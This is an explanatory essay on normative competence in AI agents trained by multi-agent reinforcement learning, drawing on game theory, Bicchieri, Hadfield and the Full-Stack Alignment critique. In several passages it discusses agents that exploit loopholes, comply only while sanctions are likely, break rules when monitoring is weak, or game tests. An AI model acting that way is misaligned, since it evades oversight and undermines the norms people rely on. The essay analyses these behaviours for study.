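# Normative competence in AI agents: can agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning recognise, follow and adapt social norms?

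## What is a social norm, and what does multi-agent reinforcement learning train?

A social norm is a rule of behaviour, such as queueing for a bus, that members of a group expect each other to follow. They disapprove of or punish those who break it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents in a shared environment, where each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward. Researchers disagree about whether agents trained this way have normative competence, which is the ability to find out which norms a group enforces and to act on them. Some authors also include the ability to adapt norms and justify them. Some researchers argue that these agents will lack normative competence when they have to deal with a human group.

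An agent may learn what a norm is without following it, and it could do both without any understanding of what the norm is for. Evidence on one of these points is weak evidence on the others, and they are easy to confuse.

### Habits, conventions and norms

In many countries nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is a shared habit rather than a social norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives this example in *The Rules We Live By*, explaining that she would brush her teeth whether or not she expected anyone else to.

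Driving on the right is different, since each driver does it because the others do. If everyone else switched to the left, a sensible driver would too. Philosophers call such a pattern a convention, and the usual starting point is David Lewis's work of 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) places Lewis among the philosophers who explain norms and conventions in terms of people's interactions and self-fulfilling expectations. On this analysis, drivers face a coordination problem in which each cares far more about matching the others than about which side they use, so a convention needs little enforcement. People say that a driver "ought" to keep right, but Bicchieri reads this as prudential advice to anyone who wants to avoid killing someone or being killed.

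Social norms in her sense begin where interests pull apart. Whoever cuts the cake would like the bigger slice, and a rule of equal division asks the cutter to give it up. She calls such situations mixed-motive, because the parties' interests conflict although all of them could gain from a shared rule. Her definition takes a rule R, a type of mixed-motive situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough people in P know that R exists and applies to S, and prefer to conform to it on two conditions:

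- they believe that enough others conform (she calls this an empirical expectation);
- they believe that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation), and, for some people, that those others also want them to conform and may sanction them.

A sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm, from a frown or silence to exclusion or a fine. Some people follow a norm simply because others expect it and they accept that expectation as legitimate, while others need the prospect of a sanction.

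Under this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody is visibly following it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. The norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night, but an observer counting returned favours would have found few. Prohibitions are also hard to observe. If a norm forbids staring at strangers, an outsider sees only that people don't stare, which could have many causes. A rule that most members of a group privately dislike can also last for years if each member thinks the others comply because they believe in it.

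Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm changes. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs will defect whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two players who follow a norm of cooperation rank the outcomes differently. Each likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting on a cooperator, and finally being the lone cooperator. Each therefore does best by doing what the other does. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, and it holds only while each player expects the other to follow it.

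Sanctions can have a similar effect on players who care only about their payoffs. If a player who defects on a cooperator can expect to lose 2, the payoff from defecting falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) draws the same distinction in human psychology: a person can comply with a norm as an end in itself or for an outside reason such as fear of punishment, and most people's motives are probably a mixture. An agent that maximises reward complies only for outside reasons, unless its designers write conformity into the reward.

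### One learner, then many

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being told which action was right. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each available action a probability. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Because an action can affect later rewards, the agent maximises a sum over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) makes distant rewards count for less.

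The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) describes a two-player version, and the parts are the same for any number of players. An invented orchard with four agents serves as an example.

- The states describe everything about the environment that matters: where each agent stands and which trees bear fruit.
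- A joint action is the combination of what all four agents do at one step. One picks, two walk, one strikes a neighbour.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the joint action. A picked tree is bare for a while.
- Each agent has its own reward function, which depends on the state, the joint action and the state that follows. Fruit brings 1, say, and receiving a blow costs 2.

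Each agent then learns its own policy. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the field as the search for optimal policies for two or more agents in a shared environment.

This list has no entry for norms. If the four agents have a norm against picking from a neighbour's tree, the norm consists in their policies, under which they leave the tree alone and strike any agent that doesn't. To a single agent, the norm is a fact about what happens to its reward when it tries to pick from a neighbour's tree, and the agent has to discover that fact. Researchers usually assume that the agents start with no knowledge of the transition probabilities or of any agent's reward function, including their own, and in many games an agent sees only the part of the environment near it.

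Theorists often work with Markov policies, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as policies under which an action depends only on the current state and the step number. An agent with such a policy cannot single out whoever stole fruit ten steps ago unless the state carries some trace of the theft, such as a mark on the thief. Delayed punishment of norm violations therefore needs either a state that records the violation or an agent with memory. Engineers commonly supply memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

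All the agents learn at the same time, so each one adapts to others that are also changing. The policy an agent ends up with suits the group it trained in, but it may not suit a different group.

### Equilibria, and which one a group is in

A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no agent gains by departing alone. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) applies this idea to Markov games, where a set of policies, one for each agent, is an equilibrium if no agent can increase its own expected total reward by switching policy while the others keep theirs. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent can gain by switching, but only up to some small amount.

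An equilibrium is stable by definition, but it need not be good for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection is the equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Many games also have more than one equilibrium. If two drivers each get a reward of 1 when they keep to the same side of the road and 0 when they don't, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. Hunting the stag together is the better equilibrium, but if each expects the other to hunt hares, both will hunt hares. That is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone.

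Suppose an agent new to a town had a complete description of the driving game, including every state, action, transition and reward. It could calculate that everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both stable, but it still would not know which side to drive on. It could learn that only from evidence about what the town's drivers do.

For some norms, but not all, where a group ends up can depend on where it began. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) reviews a model in which people like to resemble those around them. When people choose between separate options, as with a dress code, the model has several stable equilibria, so different local customs can persist side by side. When they choose on a continuous scale, as with the size of a tip, behaviour converges on a single equilibrium wherever it started, and considerations other than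 resemblance determine that equilibrium.

Sontuoso also notes that classical game theory identifies the policies experienced players would settle on, whereas multi-agent reinforcement learning follows agents as they gain that experience. This makes multi-agent reinforcement learning suitable for studying how a norm comes about.

### The arithmetic of punishment

Suppose an agent can gain a reward of 2 from a forbidden act in front of three onlookers. Each onlooker independently punishes the act with probability 0.5, and each punishment reduces the agent's reward by 2. The expected penalty is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, which exceeds the gain, so an agent that maximises its expected reward doesn't commit the act. If the probability falls to 0.25, the expected penalty falls to 1.5. The act then yields 0.5 on average, so the same agent commits it, even though its reward function hasn't changed.

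| Onlookers who punish | Offender's net result | Chance, if each punishes with probability 0.5 | Chance, if each punishes with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | −2 | 37.5% | 14.1% |
| 3 | −4 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Average | | −1 | +0.5 |

A learner sees only single outcomes, not these averages. At the higher rate, one attempt in eight still ends with a profit of 2, so it may need many attempts before it learns to keep away.

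In general, the agent complies when n × p × c is greater than g, where n is the number of onlookers, p is the chance that each one punishes, c is what the offender loses from each punishment, and g is the gain from the act. With three onlookers and the values above, the threshold for p is 1/3, and doubling the number of onlookers halves it.

The inequality has no term for what the act is or whether it hurts anyone. The sum comes to 3 against 2 whether the rule forbids theft, wearing a blue hat that is worth 2 to its wearer, or helping a stranger. Punishment can therefore sustain rules that serve the group, rules that damage it, and what some researchers call silly rules, which can be broken without material harm.

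The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson made the best-known version of this point in 1992, using an evolutionary model in which strategies spread if those who use them do well. They argued that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "or anything else", in the words of their title. Raihani and Bshary's review *Punishment* (2019) credits Boyd and Richerson with showing that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group.

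Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, disagreed. People in his model may contribute to a common project, free-ride on it, stay out of it, or contribute and also punish. Punishers can enter the population and come to dominate it, but they can apparently enforce only strategies that improve payoffs. The option of staying out probably explains much of the difference, since it is hard to hold people to a ruinous rule if they can opt out. Most training environments fix the set of agents in advance and don't let them opt out, which would put them closer to Boyd and Richerson's case.

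The calculation also depends on the three onlookers objecting to the same act. If each punished a different act, still with probability 0.5, the expected penalty for any one act would be 1, and the agent would commit all three. The group therefore needs a classification institution, which is anything that determines which acts are punishable, from shared custom to a court.

### Who pays for the punishing?

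The onlookers in the example are carrying out third-party punishment: they punish a breach that did them no harm. So far they have lost nothing by doing it. Suppose instead that a punisher immediately loses 1 for each act of punishment, through effort or the risk of a fight. Punishment may reduce later offences, which would benefit everyone in the group, including onlookers who didn't punish. In economists' terms, punishers provide a public good, and cooperators who don't punish can exploit them (Henrich and Boyd, 2001).

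In a larger group, enforcement can weaken as onlookers drop out one by one. Suppose there are six onlookers, each ready to punish with probability 0.5, and a potential offender faces an expected penalty of 6 against a gain of 2. The expected penalty falls to 5 when one onlooker drops out, and to 3 when two more follow. The potential offender still does best to comply, so each dropout has avoided the burden of enforcement and lost nothing. When a fourth leaves, the expected penalty equals the gain, and when a fifth leaves, the potential offender does better by committing the forbidden act.

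Withdrawing cooperation cannot easily replace punishment. It works between two people, but *When Punishment Pays* (2013) points out that in a bigger group nobody can use it against one defector without damaging everyone's cooperation. Krasnow and colleagues, in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), add that cooperators who withdraw also lose the benefits of cooperation. Punishment can target one person, but it creates what they call the second-order free rider problem.

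In Boyd and Richerson's solution, punishers also punish those who fail to punish. The same inequality applies, because skipping a punishment is an act with a gain, here the 1 that it saves. If two others each sanction the shirker with probability 0.5, and each sanction takes 2 from the shirker, the expected penalty is 2, which is more than the gain. But sanctioning shirkers is also a burden, so somebody must sanction those who skip it, and so on at each higher level. Henrich and Boyd try to stop this regress with conformity. Breaches become rarer at each higher level, so the saving from not punishing them shrinks, until even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it.

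Punishing lowers an agent's payoff only when there is someone to punish, whereas cooperating lowers it every time. So in a group where nearly everyone complies, being willing to punish hardly reduces an agent's payoff. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) builds on this difference. The loss is rarely zero, since people make mistakes and learning agents explore by trying forbidden acts at random. Punishing may also benefit the punisher. Raihani and Bshary mention that the target may cooperate more afterwards and that witnesses may treat the punisher better.

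Gonzalez-Cabrera cites experiments in which third parties pay to punish others, and notes that evidence of third-party punishment among great apes is hard to find. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) reports considerable disagreement over whether people punish at their own expense outside economic games and outside the Western, industrialised societies where most such experiments take place.

Artificial agents are a simpler case, because they will learn to punish if punishing raises their own reward, and designers can set that reward directly. In one experiment that Sontuoso describes, agents receive a reward for punishing others who pick poisonous berries. The designers supply the motive for enforcement, so the agents only have to learn whom to punish and which berries to avoid.

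## What does it mean to say that such agents will be normatively incompetent?

Agents that learn which berries to avoid learn it from other agents in the same simulation, whereas *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that take over jobs in human groups, such as driving a car or moderating a forum. In a table of likely failures, the paper states that agents using, for example, multi-agent reinforcement learning "cannot recognize existing norms". The next entry, "Unable to adapt norms or understand their deeper functions", has no subject, so it may describe the same agents or language models that work from written principles. The paper also criticises those language models for adapting norms badly.

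They call such agents "norm-blind" and forecast that, once these agents are common in human roles, they risk weakening the informal understandings and mutual expectations that hold social order together. They give no date or probability for this forecast.

The running text makes a milder claim than the table, that methods centred on individual preferences are "likely to ignore or abuse" norms. The appendix describes ways to build agents that learn norms from collective behaviour or from sanctions, but it doesn't explain why an agent trained only on reward could not do the same.

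An earlier research plan by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a group of researchers and policymakers that includes Zhi-Xuan, describes in more detail what might go wrong. Agents may break unwritten norms for sharing a road or a website's bandwidth by using too much of it. They may miss the purpose of a rule, as when a moderator agent bans people for using slurs they have reclaimed. Sophisticated agents may also exploit loopholes or enforce rules only when it suits them.

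These failures can have different causes. An agent that hogs the road may not know the norm, or may know it and gain by breaking it. An agent that exploits a loophole has to know the rule fairly well. Evidence that agents exploit loopholes in a norm would therefore count against the claim that they cannot recognise it.

### Three ways to represent what people value

The claim comes from a criticism of how engineers represent values. Edelman and colleagues sort the existing methods into two groups and propose a third.

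The older group is preferentist. A preferentist model ranks or scores outcomes, and the ranking only has to be consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the same label and argues that preferences miss the "thick" content of human values. Recommender systems that maximise engagement are preferentist, as is the common practice of training language models on people's choices between two answers. Multi-agent reinforcement learning also belongs to this group, because a reward function scores outcomes. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others.

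In the text-based group, developers write values down as sentences and rely on a language model to interpret them. Suppose a model is instructed to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which response is helpful. Free text can also contain anything, including political slogans.

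A thick model restricts what can count as a value or a norm and represents how it connects to other things people care about. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which constrains sentences without determining what people say. For a norm, the model might require that the relevant community practises or accepts the rule, which would exclude a passing fashion, and might also include the rule's purpose.

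In the orchard example from the previous section, a preferentist model of the rule about a neighbour's tree contains only the fact that agents rank leaving the fruit above taking it. A text-based model contains the sentence "Do not pick from a neighbour's tree". A thick model could add that the group enforces the rule so that whoever tends a tree gets its fruit. If the neighbour moves away and the fruit starts to rot, only the thick model contains a reason to think that picking may now be acceptable. A language model trained on a lot of text about property might infer the rule's purpose from the sentence alone. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers hope for this, but reply that nobody can verify that the model has inferred the right structure.

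The paper's most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from three of its authors. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some participants who first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible ended up naming considerations such as a chance to talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair.

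That result is encouraging for collecting values from people, but it doesn't test whether an agent with a thick model can recognise a norm. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### The argument as premises

Edelman and colleagues leave several steps of their argument implicit. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. *Theory.* An agent in multi-agent reinforcement learning has a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions.
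2. *Theory.* These numbers express how good an outcome is, but not why it is good or what it means to anyone.
3. *Theory.* To recognise a norm, an agent must distinguish what a group requires from what its members merely happen to do. To adapt the norm, it must know what the norm is for.
4. *Testable prediction.* Training on reward alone will not produce these abilities.
5. *Testable prediction.* In a human group, the agent will therefore ignore or exploit the group's norms.
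6. *Forecast about society.* If many such agents take over human roles, the informal order will fray.

Premise 2 is a claim about what is practical. Edelman and colleagues accept that a utility function could encode reasons, but only with "impractically large state spaces".

The weakest step in the argument is from premise 2 to premise 4, because an agent's learned policy may draw distinctions that the designer didn't write into the reward function. An agent receives a blow if it picks a neighbour's fruit but loses nothing if it skips a shared habit. An agent that confuses habits with enforced norms will collect less reward, so training gives it some pressure to tell them apart. To test whether it succeeds, an experimenter could place a trained agent in a group that has one habit and one enforced norm, both equally common, and see whether the agent treats them differently.

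Premise 4 looks stronger when applied to a rule's purpose. An agent receives the same punishment whether the rule protects a harvest or bans blue hats, so its reward contains little information about what the rule is for. The agent might therefore pass a test of norm recognition and still fail when circumstances change.

Edelman and colleagues cite no experiment for premise 4 in their table. An older draft, *Better AI and Institutions via Thick Models of Choice*, comes closer to evidence by mentioning that the equilibria context-free models predict differ from those observed among real cooperating agents. But this would show only that the models describe people badly, and an agent built on such a model could still learn from humans what they punish.

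Premise 5 needs its own test, since an agent may recognise a norm and comply with it purely to avoid sanctions.

Laboratory experiments can't settle premise 6, but it has a plausible mechanism. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which builds on work by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, people will have less reason to obey norms if AI agents replace human partners and don't punish breaches. In the earlier example, three onlookers created an expected penalty of 3 against a gain of 2. If AI agents that never object replace two of the onlookers, the penalty falls to 1, which is less than the gain from the forbidden act, even though the AI agents have broken no rule. Agents that know and obey every norm could therefore still weaken the informal order, so premise 6 could come true even if premises 4 and 5 are false.

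### Competent at what?

Whether these agents are normatively incompetent depends heavily on the definition. The Knight essay uses Hadfield's, on which a normatively competent agent can detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust its behaviour in response. Suppose an AI agent runs a shop and raises its prices during a shortage. Some customers complain and others just order less. The agent has to recognise both responses as sanctions, trace them to the price rise rather than to something else, such as slow deliveries, and then change its pricing. It doesn't have to know why people object. By the essay's standard, a competent agent should also be able to predict how a group's norms will change, which takes more than a list of current rules.

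The essay defines competence relative to a probability distribution μ over possible groups, each with its own division of acts into permitted and punishable and its own way of sanctioning. An agent is ε-competent with respect to μ if its results across these groups, counting both material gains and losses from sanctions, are within ε of what an agent that already knew each group's rules would achieve.

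The smallest achievable ε depends on how a newcomer can learn. Suppose a village has two equally good wells and forbids the use of one. Either well is equally likely to be the forbidden one, and a newcomer can find out which it is only by drawing water and risking a sanction of 3. It will choose wrongly half the time, so on average it will end up 1.5 behind a local. No learner can do better unless it can watch the villagers or ask them.

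Hadfield's definition measures competence by reward, so it doesn't rule out agents designed to maximise reward. The underlying theory, which Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast, deliberately assumes self-interested agents with no innate concern for others. But the definition requires an agent to do well across many groups. An agent trained in only one group may fail in all the others, while an agent with memory that trained across many might pass. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes an agent designed to learn norms in much the way the definition requires.

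An agent that is competent in Hadfield's sense may still break rules. Suppose the three onlookers find an AI agent's actions hard to monitor, so they punish its breaches only half as often as a person's. The agent then gains more by breaking the rule than by following it, so the competent choice is to break it every time. The Knight essay therefore defines normative compliance separately, as low "sanction regret". This is the number of punishable acts that an agent commits beyond those in the group's equilibrium, with later acts counting for less. It includes breaches that nobody punishes. The essay likens this standard to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose judgment a moral person respects even when no real person would object.

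Researchers who test language models differ on what counts as normative competence. *Reading the Room* (2026) defines it as the capacity to discern a group's implicit social order and adhere to it, so a model that understood a norm and broke it would fail. Norms that the model knows from its original training data also don't count. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can use behaviour and sanctions to infer what a community permits, and then apply that knowledge in new situations.

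*Full-Stack Alignment* describes normatively competent agents as those that "understand and adapt to social norms appropriately", which includes knowing what the norms are for. This is more demanding than Hadfield's definition, because an agent could avoid every sanction in its group without knowing the purpose of the group's norms.

The MINT Research Lab, a Johns Hopkins University group that works on machine intelligence and normative theory, treats normative competence as moral reasoning. Its *Alignment is normative competence in action* lists four properties: sensitivity (noticing what matters in a case), grounding (connecting reasons to features of the case), justification (getting from reasons to a verdict) and coherence (making judgments that fit together). The lab doesn't focus on whether the verdict is right, since reasonable people disagree about verdicts. It expects incompetence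 to be easier to show than competence, and it distinguishes models that reason well when asked from models that notice moral considerations unprompted while they act.

Some philosophers use "normative competence" to mean what makes an agent fit to have rights and responsibilities. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* takes this approach and expresses doubt that current AI systems, however intelligent, can yet fully govern themselves under the norms people share.

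Three invented cases show how far these meanings diverge.

| | Hadfield | *Full-Stack Alignment* | MINT Research Lab | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An orchard agent that has learned to leave its neighbours' trees alone | Passes in its own group; other groups are an open question | Fails, because it doesn't know what the rule is for | Fails, because it can't give reasons | Fails |
| A chatbot that reasons well about ethics but can't pick up local customs | Fails | Fails, because it can't recognise the norms | Passes on reasoning; action is an open question | Not clearly competent |
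| A thoughtful traveller who doesn't notice disapproval abroad | Fails there | Fails there | Passes | Passes |

The chatbot example is plausible, because the strong models in *NormGym* largely followed norms once someone stated them but struggled to infer them from interaction. Calling both the chatbot and the orchard agent "normatively incompetent" would hide how different their failures are. The orchard agent has learned what its group punishes but not why, while the chatbot could discuss the reason for the rule if it knew the rule.

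### General learning or a dedicated mechanism?

Most people can learn local norms, follow them and argue about them, and psychologists disagree about what makes this possible. Nativists hold that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. If they are right, a general learning method may lack something that people have from birth, and the designers of an AI agent might have to build it in.

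A rival account, which emphasises cultural evolution, divides the capacity into implicit and explicit processes. The implicit processes behind unreflective conformity are genetically inherited, but they are general and serve many other purposes in many species. The explicit processes, with which people grasp and reason about rules, are specific to norms. Children build these through social interaction, using more basic abilities to reason and to understand other minds, rather than inheriting them genetically.

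On this account, an agent that learns from reward might already have the kind of learning that supports human conformity. To discuss or revise a norm, it would need something more, perhaps an equivalent of the conversations and corrections of childhood. This is similar to the distinction in premise 4, where reward seemed a better guide to which acts a group punishes than to why it punishes them.

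There is a similar dispute about why people punish offenders who haven't harmed them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several explanations. People may have an innate taste for punishing, fear being punished if they don't, or want to signal that they still support the group's order. The first explanation depends on human psychology, but the other two require only rational choice, so artificial agents could in principle have the same motives.

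Differences between cultures alone cannot settle the matter, because genes, individual learning and cultural teaching could each contribute to them. Proof of an inherited mechanism in people would not rule out other routes to the same ability, but human success with norms would then no longer be evidence that general learning is enough.

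## What does a game-theoretic account of norms leave out?

Edelman and his co-authors argue that a model built only from payoffs, expectations and equilibria is too thin to represent a norm. If they are right, the problem with reward-trained agents starts before training, with the terms engineers use to describe the task.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, divides the view it criticises into four theses. The first is that people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. A critic can reject the third and fourth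 theses and still accept the first. The first matters most here, because an agent that models people wrongly may misread their norms.

### Preferences record that people comply, but not why

Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking leaves out reasons, so it makes a dispute about norms look like a difference in taste. Some members of a forum may think free speech helps people find the truth, while others want to protect people's dignity and safety. They could argue, and might change each other's minds, but a preference model contains only their two opposite rankings. If a society comes to reject slavery, the same model represents this only as a change in ranking.

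Behaviour may not even show which option a person prefers. A common model in machine learning makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a shopper joins the back of the queue 88% of the time and pushes in otherwise. The model fits if queueing has utility 1, pushing in has utility 0 and β is 2. It fits equally well if queueing has utility −1 and β is −2, which describes a shopper who dislikes queueing and usually picks what she likes less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work showing that a bias towards simple explanations doesn't rule out all such alternative interpretations.

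Game theorists can reply that a utility function may contain several motives. Some economists include separate terms in the function for material payoff, loyalty to one's own standards, peers' disapproval, similarity to peers and obedience to authorities. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe utility functions that depend on both an outcome's payoff and how appropriate the group considers it, so someone may give up money to do what is appropriate. The motives are still represented as numbers, but having separate terms distinguishes motives that lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

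### Writing a norm into the payoffs

Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, gives a utility function of this kind:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max { πₘ(s with j conforming) − πₘ(s), 0 }

Here s is the combination of everyone's actions, πᵢ(s) is player i's material payoff, and kᵢ, which is zero or more, measures how much player i cares about the norm. The maximum runs over every player j to whom the norm applies and every player m other than j. Player i's utility is therefore the material payoff minus kᵢ times the largest loss that any player's breach of the norm causes another player.

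Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and let the norm be to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. Defecting on a cooperator cuts the victim's payoff from 3 to 0, so it lowers each player's utility by 3k. A player's utilities are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 − 3k |
| The player defects | 4 − 3k | 1 |

If k is 0, the utilities equal the original payoffs, and defection is always better. Once k exceeds 1/3, each player does best by matching the other's choice. This is the coordination game from the first section. For example, if k is 2, the four utilities are 3, −6, −2 and 1, which rank the outcomes in the order given there.

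A player's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. A player with k = 2 who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q expects 9q − 6 from cooperating and 1 − 3q from defecting. Cooperation is better only if q is above 7/12, or about 58%. A larger k lowers this threshold, but never below one half, so even a player who cares a great deal about the norm will defect if it thinks the other is more likely to defect than cooperate.

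This answers part of the objection. The k term applies even when nobody is watching, so the function separates people who care about the norm from people who fear a penalty. But the function doesn't represent the norm's purpose. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, recall Kenneth Arrow's 1972 models of job discrimination, in which social norms keep employers from hiring members of a group facing racial discrimination, even though they could profit by hiring them cheaply. A taste for conformity can support this discriminatory norm as easily as a norm of fair division.

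A norm's purpose is hard to record in any model, partly because the people who follow the norm may be wrong about what it is for. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, only men who can hunt big game may eat certain cuts of meat. A hunter may believe that anyone else who ate them would fall ill or die, but Gonzalez-Cabrera doubts that the rule is the best solution to any problem of public health or meat sharing. A thick model that stored the hunter's explanation would contain a justification but the wrong function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm's useful effects are usually not the reason it arose.

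The account also leaves a practical gap for anyone building such an agent. To compute the k term, a designer has to specify what the norm requires, which a newcomer to a group doesn't know.

### Rules that create what they govern

Philosophers call a rule regulative if it governs an activity that would exist without it, as a speed limit governs driving. Constitutive rules create what they govern, as election rules make a mark on a slip of paper a vote. Bowing also depends on constitutive rules, since it expresses respect only where people treat it that way. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences cannot encode the difference between the two kinds of rule. A preference model can explain a bow only by an intrinsic reward for bowing or a later benefit to the person who bows.

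In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless argues that theories such as Bicchieri's are mistaken to define social norms through individuals' attitudes and preferences. For example, a citizen's preference for voting over staying at home presupposes the rules that make something a vote, so those rules can't simply consist of such preferences.

A game theorist can try to translate the constitutive rule into ordinary behaviour. Suppose a raised hand counts as a vote at a village meeting. The clerk counts the hands, the treasurer pays for a new well if more than half are up, and people protest if someone raises two. Given those responses, a villager who wants the well does best to raise a hand. Each response can be part of an equilibrium, and the game theorist can describe them all without using the word "vote".

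The translation gives an agent more to learn. Suppose ten of the village's rules mention votes, and the village replaces raised hands with coloured stones. An agent that has the concept of a vote has to learn only that a stone now counts as one, while an agent that learned ten separate responses to raised hands has to relearn all ten. Both could have behaved perfectly before the change, so the objection predicts slow adaptation more than outright inability. An experimenter could measure this by changing the token and counting the mistakes.

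### What if everyone did that?

People often decide what to do by asking what their role requires. A juror who wants to talk about the trial keeps quiet because the role requires it. Edelman and colleagues also point to universalisation: people ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, and reject an action if the result would be worse.

Suppose ten households share a well. An extra bucket is worth 1 to the household that takes it. The well can spare three extra buckets a day, but a fourth dries it up, and then every household loses 5. A household that expects the others to hold back gains 1 by taking an extra bucket and hurts nobody. A household that universalises compares what happens if everyone takes an extra bucket with what happens if nobody does. It holds back because each household would end up with 1 − 5 = −4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

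Yet "nobody takes extra" isn't an equilibrium, because any household would gain by being the only one to take extra. Exactly three households taking extra is an equilibrium. Ten taking extra is also an equilibrium, because once the well is dry, a household that holds back loses 5 instead of 4.

Bicchieri's function doesn't reproduce the universaliser's choice. If one household breaks a norm against extra buckets while the others hold back, nobody else loses anything, so the k term is zero however much the household cares about the norm. For the same reason, the function gives no weight to a silly rule such as a ban on blue hats. A modeller can fix this by attaching a penalty to the act itself, and the philosopher Joseph Heath has proposed building duties into expected-utility theory as constraints. But the modeller then has to decide which acts are wrong, whereas the universalising household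 can work out for itself that extra buckets are a problem, even if the village has no rule about them yet.

Agents that universalise would waste the three buckets that the well could spare. They would also never discover a ban on blue hats this way, since nothing bad happens if everyone wears one. Universalisation looks more useful for extending norms to new cases than for recognising a group's existing arbitrary norms.

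*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that designers should align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate its standards. An agent would still have to learn any unwritten part of its role from the people around it.

### Holmes's bad man

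The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it from the viewpoint of a bad man "who cares only for the material consequences". Such a man treats a fine as the price of breaking the law. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this left out people who take what he called the internal point of view. They accept a rule as a standard for judging their own conduct and other people's, and would follow it even without the threat of punishment.

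In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) applies this contrast to AI agents. He doubts that sanctions will be enough to control very capable ones. Developers may not want to build agents that can forfeit economic opportunities, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and the threat of sanctions may not deter an agent whose motives are unlike a person's. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much legal profit as possible. Schneier guesses that it would find loopholes nobody had thought of, including some that people would never notice.

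An agent with the internal point of view would obey the law even when unobserved, and might respect its spirit as well as its letter. Kolt regards it as an open question whether anyone can build such an agent. Testing for the internal point of view would also be hard, because AI agents tend to find shortcuts that let them do well on a test without achieving what it was meant to measure.

A reward-trained agent that complies only while the expected penalty exceeds the gain is Holmes's bad man. Adding Bicchieri's k term brings it part of the way towards Hart's person who accepts a rule. The agent then complies even when unobserved, and its utility also falls when one stranger wrongs another, because the term counts everyone's breaches. But someone who accepts a rule also believes that the offender has done wrong, and a drop in utility doesn't express that belief. Lahno, in *Norms as Equilibria*,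 surveys rational-choice theories of norms, including Bicchieri's, and concludes that a pure rational-choice theory cannot fully explain what normativity is or why norms motivate people.

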